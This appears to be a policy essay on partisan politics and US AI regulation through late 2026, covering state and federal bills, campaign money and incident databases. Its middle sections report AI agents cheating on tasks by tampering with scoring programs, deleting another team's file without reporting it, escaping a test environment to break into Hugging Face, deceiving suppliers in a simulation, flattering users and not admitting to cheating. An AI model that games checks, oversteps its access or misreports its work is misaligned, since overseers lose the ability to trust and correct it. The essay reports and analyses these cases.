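The order's phrase about "truthful outputs" came from the dispute over "woke AI". Trump cited as an example a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. He argued that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.

The argument has some force. Suppose that 80% of loan applicants in one group and 70% in another would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve them at those rates. If a state required equal approval rates, the bank would have to turn away some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

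But Colorado's legislators had asked companies to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, which is a looser duty than ensuring equal rates. Discriminatory decisions are also often inaccurate. The German Marshall Fund mentions hiring systems that marked down résumés containing the word "women", and fixing such a system makes it more accurate. A bank can also change the score it requires for a loan without changing the model's predictions. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that demands equal results than against one that forbids unjustified differences.

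The charge that AI regulation censors chatbots doesn't apply to the main state laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, neither of which changes what a chatbot tells its users. Opponents of these laws mainly raised cost and competition with China.

The administration complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors, chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement, and asked whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of AI. David Sacks connected state regulation with "woke AI" when he attacked Anthropic, but this was an accusation about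 the company's motives.

The complaint about cost is reasonable in principle, because a company that must follow 50 different sets of rules has higher legal expenses than one that follows a single set. But so far the rules have been similar. New York's law is almost identical to California's, and legislators elsewhere have borrowed from both.

### The bipartisan bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that offered a federal safety law in exchange for preempting state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

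The draft met resistance from both parties. The same day, a House Democratic commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted preemption but preferred to wait for a bill from the committee responsible for technology. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

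On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The largest developers would have to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Smaller developers would have lighter duties. In return, the bill would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic-risk reporting.

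*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) shows how each party's sponsors promoted the same bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for sparing startups "unnecessary federal red tape". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect".

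Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for the bill by citing an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", evidently a reference to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in cannot have inspired the bill, because the first draft was already seven weeks old.

### The laboratories ask to slow down

In September the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace, which few politicians had been willing to propose. Amodei did so on 12 September, and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) then reported similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

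Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, said the companies should slow themselves down and leave their competitors alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed, saying, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He warned that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, but said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution".

Sacks's answer overlooks why a company might race when it would rather not. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make both slow down. A company in this position can sincerely want such a rule and still refuse to slow down alone.

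Companies can slow down alone to some extent, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November. Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture is also reasonable, and some on the left distrusted the companies too. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that heavy spending, rather than safety, might be the real reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. They wanted officials to use existing laws.

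An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, so Johnson's point about China is the same one the laboratories make about their competitors. It is a serious objection to a unilateral moratorium, but not to testing and reporting requirements.

### The autumn deadlock

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a bipartisan committee with subpoena power.

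A few Republicans disagreed with Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax. But he wanted the industry to write its own rules first, and Congress to then turn some of them into law.

The most realistic attempt came from Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat with whom he had worked on an earlier AI bill. Basu described their plan as narrower than the others, requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators also considered stronger measures, including a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and a power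 for the government to block some models, with a role for the courts. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The bipartisan AI safety talks in the Senate lost momentum within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

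Disagreement over preempting state AI laws made a deal difficult. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding those laws if the federal standard was too weak. A stronger standard could win over Democrats like her, but each addition made the bill harder to accept for Republicans who wanted light regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support and that Republican senators had barely discussed AI at their policy lunch that day.

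| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main idea | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten-year ban on state AI laws** | House Republicans | Block most state and local rules | Senate removed it 99–1 in July 2025 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits and incident reports; one national standard | Introduced in July 2026; short of support in September |
| **Thune–Klobuchar plan** | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Test for catastrophic risks and report them | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
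| **Superintelligence ban** | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI | Proposed in September; Johnson rejected any moratorium |
| **Federal testing programme** | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests for dangers such as loss of control | Sponsors were asking for a vote in September |
| **"Kill switch" bill** | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Lieu was seeking support in September |

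### After the midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, in a letter that Democrats had "a two-year audition" on three priorities: affordability, accountability and AI safety (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He called for independent testing and asked colleagues to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves autonomously. He also proposed a special committee on AI, with the stated aim of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".

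Van Hollen replied with a plan to pass bipartisan bills, create a joint committee of both chambers and give existing committees more oversight of the industry. He wanted mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that by 20 November Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, which suggests they expected little from the current one.

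Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely, and overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes. With all 56 Democrats in favor, an ordinary bill would need four Republican votes, and overriding a Trump veto would need eleven. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029.

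### Both parties in the states

State legislators have split along party lines much less than Congress has. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on the safety practices of frontier developers. Democrats sponsored four, Republicans sponsored four, and one had sponsors from both parties. A Utah bill also required developers to publish plans for protecting children.

But sponsoring a bill is easier than passing one. Democrats control California and New York, whose laws came first. They also control Illinois, where legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republican legislators are evidently willing to propose such rules, but the number of bills doesn't show that their colleagues will vote for the rules against the president's wishes.

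A bill's content seems to have mattered as well as the party behind it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report covering the period up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones close to the industry's existing practice became law. The modest ones may have passed partly because they required little of companies. SB 53 fits this pattern, since breaking its reporting rules brings a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

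### What campaign money bought

AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Gage. Committees that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and AI safety and left-populist committees spent the other $44.4 million. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the same amount from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the Public First network.

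Each network backed candidates from both parties. The table covers the races Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. It also includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports the industry.

| | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** (light regulation) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| **Public First** (AI safety) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
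| **Alliance for a Better Future** (pro-industry) | None listed | 0 won, 3 lost |
| **Total** | 5 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 10 lost |

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the source of the money did. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety movement's Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. In places where the safety movement supported the Democrat, its candidate beat the industry's. Rogers also lost, after a pro-industry group spent about $1 million supporting a candidate who wanted to slow AI down.

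These results are weak evidence that voters rewarded either position, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They also don't show that the money was wasted, because a committee can influence politicians who fear becoming its next target, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million left.

Voters were clearer about data centers, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, so a voter worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction.

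### How much does partisan framing explain?

Stories about "woke" or right-wing chatbots explain only a small part of this record. Republicans and Democrats on the House task force finished their joint recommendations ten months after the February 2024 controversy over Gemini's pictures, which would be unlikely if such stories had driven the parties apart. The stories directly affected the order on federal purchases and the attack on Colorado's law, but they hardly featured in the Senate talks, where the parties disagreed about how strong federal rules should be and what should happen to state ones.

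Partisan stories about AI failures may have affected legislation indirectly by making conservatives suspicious of anyone who talks about safety. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other reasons for suspicion. When Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, he was arguing that it would not win the AI race, rather than that it would make chatbots woke.

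Trump's control of his party explains more. Magaziner said the president's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress", and Vince Fong, a California Republican, called Trump's leadership "critical". The timing fits this explanation, though Mathur's survey has no earlier count for comparison. But Republican senators rejected the ten-year ban, and their leaders later left preemption out of the defence bill. Trump has been much better at discouraging federal rules than at getting Congress to cancel state ones, partly because he can veto a bill without majority support in Congress.

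Republicans' most consistent argument against AI regulation is rivalry with China, which would probably matter even without Trump. But many Democrats worry about China too, so the rivalry explains the party split only if Republicans give it more weight or think even modest rules would slow American companies down, and some appear to do both.

The influence of industry money is harder to judge. It may explain why some Democrats dislike the label "critical", and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the sums "obviously" affect members of Congress. Lobbyists on both sides were also spending heavily, in what Forbes described as a $150 million war over state laws. But companies and investors have courted both parties, and the safety side outspent its opponents in the midterms, so money explains Congress's slowness better than it explains the difference between the parties.

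The most important cause of the partisan split may be that Republicans usually want less regulation of business than Democrats do. "I want a more permissive environment in regulation," Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, told Mathur, a preference that could apply equally to banking or oil. This difference between the parties would have produced much of the split even without any chatbot scandal. It also helps explain the exceptions, since Republicans who break with their party, such as Josh Hawley, tend to distrust large technology companies in general.

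The next Congress could help show how much Republican opposition to AI safety rules comes from Trump's influence and how much from the party's own beliefs. His tone on guardrails had softened by November. If he endorses a safety bill and Republicans who called such rules unnecessary then vote for it, they probably opposed the rules more because of him than on principle.

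## Which failures gained attention and which were passed over?

Partisan stories about chatbots explain little of Congress's record on AI, but they could still have done harm by drawing attention away from failures that neither party had adopted as an issue. The most likely examples are chatbots that flatter their users and AI agents that cheat on their tasks. Both problems are common and officials have done little about either, but it is much harder to show that partisanship is the reason.

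### Eight failures compared

The table below compares eight ways an AI system can go wrong. Some of the evidence comes from incidents and some from tests. For hateful output, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, published models' scores on a Stanford benchmark where 1 is the safest possible result. The "content safety" part of that benchmark covers more than hate speech, and the scores are a year old. For invented facts, *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) gives one model's result on a test of factual knowledge. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers both flattery and cheating. For agents that act without permission, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

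| | Evidence that it occurs now | Party label | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political slant** | In June 2026, 7% to 80% of answers gave only left-leaning arguments, depending on the model | Republican cause ("woke AI") | Executive order and purchasing rules; letters from Republican attorneys general |
| **Hateful output** | Grok 4 scored 0.51 for content safety and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.88, according to the Future of Life Institute | Mostly critics of Musk | Complaints abroad; one delayed federal deal |
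| **Sexual images** | Grok was still making them without consent in October 2026 | Both parties, though Democrats objected to Grok first | Take It Down Act; investigations; two state lawsuits |
| **Harm to minors** | Chat records in lawsuits over teenagers' suicides | Both parties | Several bills through committee; lawsuit by state attorneys general |
| **Invented facts** | Grok 4.7 had a 29% hallucination rate, according to Cross | None, unless the victims are partisans | Questions at a Senate hearing and letters about Gemma |
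| **Flattery of users** | Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a sycophancy rate of 17.0%, according to Gray Swan | None | Little aimed at flattery itself |
| **Cheating on tasks** | Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model | None | Little until cheating led to the Hugging Face break-in |
| **Agents acting without permission** | OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked "real people and organizations" during British tests, according to Muncaster | Both parties, though Republican leaders resisted new rules | Senate investigation and hearing; federal subpoenas; California lawsuit |

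The failures that alarmed both parties drew the heaviest official response, with a criminal law, subpoenas and lawsuits. Political slant, the failure with the clearest party label, led to rules about what federal agencies may buy.

Unlike the other seven failures, flattery seldom looks like a failure to the user. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to complain to a senator. Officials may also have dealt with part of the problem as a mental health issue, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts.

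### What the AI Incident Database counts

A better test of neglect would compare how often each failure happens with how much attention it gets. Incident databases mostly reflect attention, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

The AI Incident Database, the best-known record of AI failures, collects news reports submitted by the public. Its editors combine all reports of one event into a single entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. The database has grown quickly since. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, wrote that the first ten months of 2025 brought more incidents than all of 2024.

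A language model sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious use, 261 under safety failures and limitations, 219 under discrimination and toxic content, and 109 under misinformation. None of these categories is specific to political slant. A slanted answer could go under discrimination or misinformation, or the database might leave it out, so the totals can't show whether slant gets more attention than it deserves.

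According to Booth, reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, were eight times as common as in 2022. Researchers at MIT found that the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. But scams have played almost no part in the arguments over "woke" and right-wing AI. One reason may be that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, which leaves partisans with no company to blame.

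Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise in these figures partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some incidents. The number of incidents is also a poor guide to scale, because the database combines multiple reports into single incidents. Grok's millions of sexualised pictures could appear as one entry, and so could one man's complaint about one answer.

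### How a complaint becomes an incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated collection. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 16,133 entries at the end of June 2026. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal or human rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

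The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor finds incidents and hazards in the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and if the results disagree with the event's original label, the event gets the most common label among its articles. A third model writes the title, the summary and the type of harm from three articles, preferably from highly ranked outlets. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

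This system processed Wynton Hall's complaint that Gemini named only Republican senators as violating its hate speech policy. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* classifies it as an incident with reputational harm. The OECD's list of harms does not include reputational damage, so the model counted it as a violation of rights and a harm to communities. The model's output also included the claim that the senators had faced accusations "without apparent basis".

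The models used only written accounts of Gemini. None of them repeated Hall's request or tested whether a neutral reading of the policy would have produced the same list. The entry is therefore good evidence that the complaint made the news, but not evidence about whether Gemini is slanted. This limits what the monitor can reveal about partisan attention, because a complaint becomes more likely to enter the database if one party's media promote it, and the longer list of incidents then seems to justify the coverage.

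The monitor also lists things that hardly anyone would call failures. In June 2026 its hazards included cameras that help German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and a Mexican student project to predict forest fires. The model's stated reason for including the fire app was that it could "plausibly lead to preventing" harm, but a hazard is defined as something that could plausibly lead to harm. The methodology page gives the average number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The total of 16,133 is too unreliable to use as a measure of how often AI goes wrong.

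Neither database can include failures that nobody reports. If California's lawsuit is right, OpenAI had told the public about only a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents, and people who relied on the news could not have known about the rest.

### Coverage and legislation by subject

Political slant in the news could distort these counts further, but nobody seems to have measured it. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), business students Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian grouped the AI Incident Database's reports by topic. In 2015 and 2016, many reports concerned racism and sexism in search results. Robots were prominent until about 2018, when reporters turned to predictive policing and other social effects. Reports about ChatGPT and deepfakes surged in 2023, and self-driving cars were prominent throughout. The students acknowledged that outlets' political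 biases could affect coverage, but did not separate left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones.

An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorted reports from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes. It found that some themes' share of coverage grew, some shrank, and some rose and fell. The paper doesn't divide the outlets by politics. It is reasonable to suspect that conservative outlets gave more space to Gemini's pictures and liberal outlets gave more to Grok's posts, but for now this rests on impressions from individual articles.

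Counts of legislation are also incomplete. States have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to McQue, while the German Marshall Fund counted nine on the safety practices of frontier developers. The two counts may overlap and cover different periods, but a gap that wide suggests state legislators have given far more attention to what chatbots do to users than to how developers test their most powerful models. The difference has little to do with party, since bills on both subjects had sponsors from both parties.

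There seems to be no published tally of congressional hearings by type of AI failure. The Senate held hearings on chatbots and children in September 2025 and on rogue AI agents a year later. Accusations invented by Gemma came up at a hearing in between. Three hearings are too few to show a pattern, but nothing in them suggests that partisan complaints crowded out other complaints.

### Cheating does not follow political reputation

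Gray Swan's cheating test covers a failure that receives little political attention. It gives agents ordinary tasks and measures how often they take a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

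The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. A model's score is its average cheating rate across the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Political reputation of the company or its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Left-leaning in surveys and in The Washington Post's test |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** (Anthropic) | 4.1% | "Radical left" and "woke", according to Trump |
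| **Gemini 4 Neon** (Google) | 8.0% | "Woke" since the pictures of 2024 |
| **Claude Opus 5** (Anthropic) | 14.1% | As for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| **Grok 4.7** (Musk's SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | Associated with Musk and the right |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** (Google) | 62.8% | As for Gemini 4 Neon |

Models from the same company cheated at very different rates, which an owner's politics cannot explain. One of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as another, although both had the same owner and presumably much the same staff. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. These results count against two conclusions that somebody might draw from the results for Astra and Grok alone: that progressive companies build more honest agents, and that Musk's politics had made his company careless.

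Small differences in the ranking mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different behavior, since an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, though it publishes the data and says it pays for the public tests itself. None of this could plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%.

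A few months earlier, the British government's AISI had found cheating in every model it tested. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, agents had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated computer system, within set rules. Some searched the internet for the solution or attacked systems that were out of bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times and caught GPT-5.4 cheating in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

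A model with a low cheating score can still be dishonest in other settings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave each of three models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A conservative and a progressive could each use one of these examples to tell a story about the company behind it, but each would have to ignore the other two.

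Cheating by AI models deserves more attention than it gets. According to Faisal, Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to cheat, by fooling a scoring program.

### Failures that fit in a screenshot

Nearly every failure that became a partisan story produced text or an image that people could post online. The poems about Trump and Biden, Gemini's images of the founding fathers, Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and Gemma's false accusations all fit on a phone screen, and readers could judge them in seconds. Many readers could also try the same request themselves.

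A screenshot shows that a failure happened but not how often. Suppose a chatbot gives an outrageous answer once in 100,000 requests, and a million people ask it something similar. About ten of them will see the outrageous answer, and a single post about it can start a national argument. But an agent that cheats on half its tasks can go unnoticed for months, because its user sees a finished job. Asking the agent doesn't help much, since the models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

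Screenshots therefore draw more attention to rare, vivid failures than to common, hidden ones, but they don't explain why some failures become partisan. Parents could show senators their children's conversations with chatbots, and sexual deepfakes are pictures by definition, yet both cases united the parties. The Hugging Face break-in produced no memorable image but still led to a Senate hearing. A failure that is easy to show is more likely to become a partisan story, but it also needs content or victims that one party cares about more than the other.

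This evidence is biased too, because people remember the partisan stories that spread, and stories spread more easily with a picture attached. A fair test would have engineers list failures first and then check which ones politicians mentioned.

### Blaming the owner or fixing the model

Blaming a failure on someone's motives tends to suggest a remedy aimed at that person. After Google withdrew Gemma from its website for developers, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office quoted her in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025) as saying that Google had a long history of "smearing conservatives" and referring to the model's "so-called 'hallucinations'". Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, reported that she also argued in a newspaper that Google's AI systems should be shut down. Castro agreed that the accusation against her was false and that anyone would be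 angry about it, but denied that the case showed political bias.

Shutting down Google's systems would be a sensible demand if the company wanted to smear conservatives. But if Gemma generates false criminal allegations about people of every party, the useful remedies are to test it with many names, train it to respond "I don't know" when it lacks reliable information, and keep it away from users who expect reliable facts. Replacing Google's executives with Republicans would not stop the false allegations.

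Remedies for cheating are technical, which makes them harder to turn into a political demand. Developers can read transcripts, use a second model to monitor the first, and change the training so that shortcuts earn no reward. AISI considers better training the more fundamental remedy but warns that it may not be easy, because people had already reported such behaviour in frontier models more than a year earlier.

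Yet partisan complaints have also produced technical remedies, and people who object to an owner's motives can end up asking for the kind of measurement that engineers want. Trump's order against "woke AI" led the Energy Department to require tests with paired prompts, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests of political bias within months of the order. Gray Swan's tracker now lists bias as a risk area, alongside loss of control.

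Motives also matter for some failures. No test before release would have caught the political instruction that somebody added to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. Restricting who may change a prompt and publishing the changes would protect better against a person with an agenda. A conservative can add that motives affect which tests a company writes. These are good arguments for examining the owner as well as the model, but examining the owner doesn't help with cheating, because no owner wants it.

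### Other explanations

Novelty, ease of understanding and identifiable victims could each explain much of the same pattern without any help from partisanship.

Novelty can explain some of what AI journalists covered. Chen and colleagues found that reporters lost interest in robots and turned to chatbots once ChatGPT appeared, although self-driving cars stayed in the news. The Hugging Face break-in was also new, whereas researchers had been describing cheating agents for some time. But novelty does not explain the interest in political slant well, since that interest has lasted since early 2023 even though the basic complaint has barely changed.

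How easy a failure is to understand explains more of the attention it received. It takes one sentence to explain that a chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers and several to explain how an agent fooled a scoring program. The same behaviour by agents attracted far more attention in July 2026, once journalists could summarise it as "AI hacks another company". This explanation is hard to separate from the one about screenshots, because most failures that are easy to show are also easy to understand.

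Deepfakes and harm to children have identifiable victims, which helps explain why politicians acted on them and perhaps why they paid less attention to flattery. Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher who built the tool that sorts the AI Incident Database, told Booth that misinformation and the erosion of privacy and rights are less obvious in any single incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall". Political slant is the exception, because it gets plenty of attention even though nobody can name a person hurt by a lopsided answer about tax policy. Partisanship probably explains more of the attention there than it does for the other failures.

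### What would have happened otherwise

We can say that partisan stories crowded out coverage of cheating only if we know how much coverage cheating would have had without them. Suppose newspapers ran 500 articles about "woke AI" in a month and 20 about cheating agents. Without the 500, they might have run 60 about cheating, because editors had space to fill, or only 5, because it was the row over "woke AI" that led newspapers to hire reporters who understood chatbots. We therefore can't tell from the 20 articles whether the partisan stories reduced coverage of cheating or increased it.

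According to the OECD, AI incidents and hazards seem to be getting more media attention, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Total AI news is therefore growing faster than coverage of failures, and failures of every kind compete with many stories about products and investment. This makes it less likely that some failures simply crowded out others. A story about an agent that cheats may be more likely to lose its place to one about share prices than to one about the dispute over Gemini.

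A failure can also get little coverage without being neglected. Most cheating in tests harms nobody, so it is reasonable for newspapers to give it less space than a child's death. Anyone who calls a failure neglected needs some measure of the damage it does or could do. Both databases include severity ratings, but language models assign them from news reports, so the ratings miss any damage that journalists did not describe.

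Researchers could compare coverage of technical safety reports that happened to appear during a partisan chatbot scandal with coverage of similar reports from quieter weeks. Companies sometimes release bad news when public attention is elsewhere, so the comparison should use only reports whose authors had announced the publication date in advance.

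## Does taking sides help or harm the case for AI safety?

Advocates of stricter AI rules disagree about whether to welcome a party's support. Some want to keep the issue nonpartisan, because a party that defines itself against AI safety could block new laws for years. Others think stricter rules are already so popular that a partisan fight would force Trump to give way.

### The case for avoiding party labels

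The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, and between appearances she posts constantly about zoning. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will start to wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid. The essay argues that leading AI safety figures make the same mistake on social media.

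The author accepts that AI safety is political, since only governments can impose liability or sign treaties. The complaint is about "hobby politics", meaning opinions on unrelated subjects such as immigration or the Middle East. These cost the movement credibility with people who don't already agree with it. The essay proposes three rules:

- Safety organisations should endorse no one, except perhaps over AI safety, and take no position on other issues.
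- The more public someone's safety job is, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately recruit champions on both the left and the right.

Advocates could follow all three rules and still see the issue become partisan, because they don't control who else takes it up. In September 2026, Common Dreams published *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, which linked unease about AI to unease about a warming planet and also appeared in the climate campaigner Bill McKibben's newsletter. A Republican who dislikes climate policy may well assume that backing AI safety means backing climate policy too.

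One reader replied that the movement's aversion to the left had already done harm. This reader argued that people with a left-wing suspicion of profit would have opposed the AI companies from outside instead of joining them. Another commenter answered that much of the left considers AI a scam and so doesn't share the movement's main worry.

### How climate change became partisan

Climate change is the usual warning against taking sides. Around 1990, Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned about it. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party increasingly predicted concern about the environment, especially about global warming. People seemed to divide by party only as they learned more about the issue and became familiar with cues from political elites. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public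 Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), climate change went from a "hard" issue, which had seemed to require technical expertise, to an "easy" one, on which many people's reactions are "familiar, stable, and symbolic".

Researchers and activists dispute who caused this. The asteroid essay mostly blames industries that stood to lose money and spent decades portraying climate change as a left-wing cause. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) puts more weight on Democratic politicians. It combined nearly 200 opinion polls, going back to 1986, with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash and support that interpretation with an experiment on 3,000 Americans. In *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, published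 by the Breakthrough Institute, they add that there is "relatively little evidence" that industry misinformation directly and meaningfully influenced the public.

The two explanations are compatible, since companies could have persuaded Republican politicians, who then persuaded their voters. The polling evidence has a weakness. Democrats tended to talk about climate change when proposing laws, so Republicans may have been reacting to the proposals rather than to the people making them.

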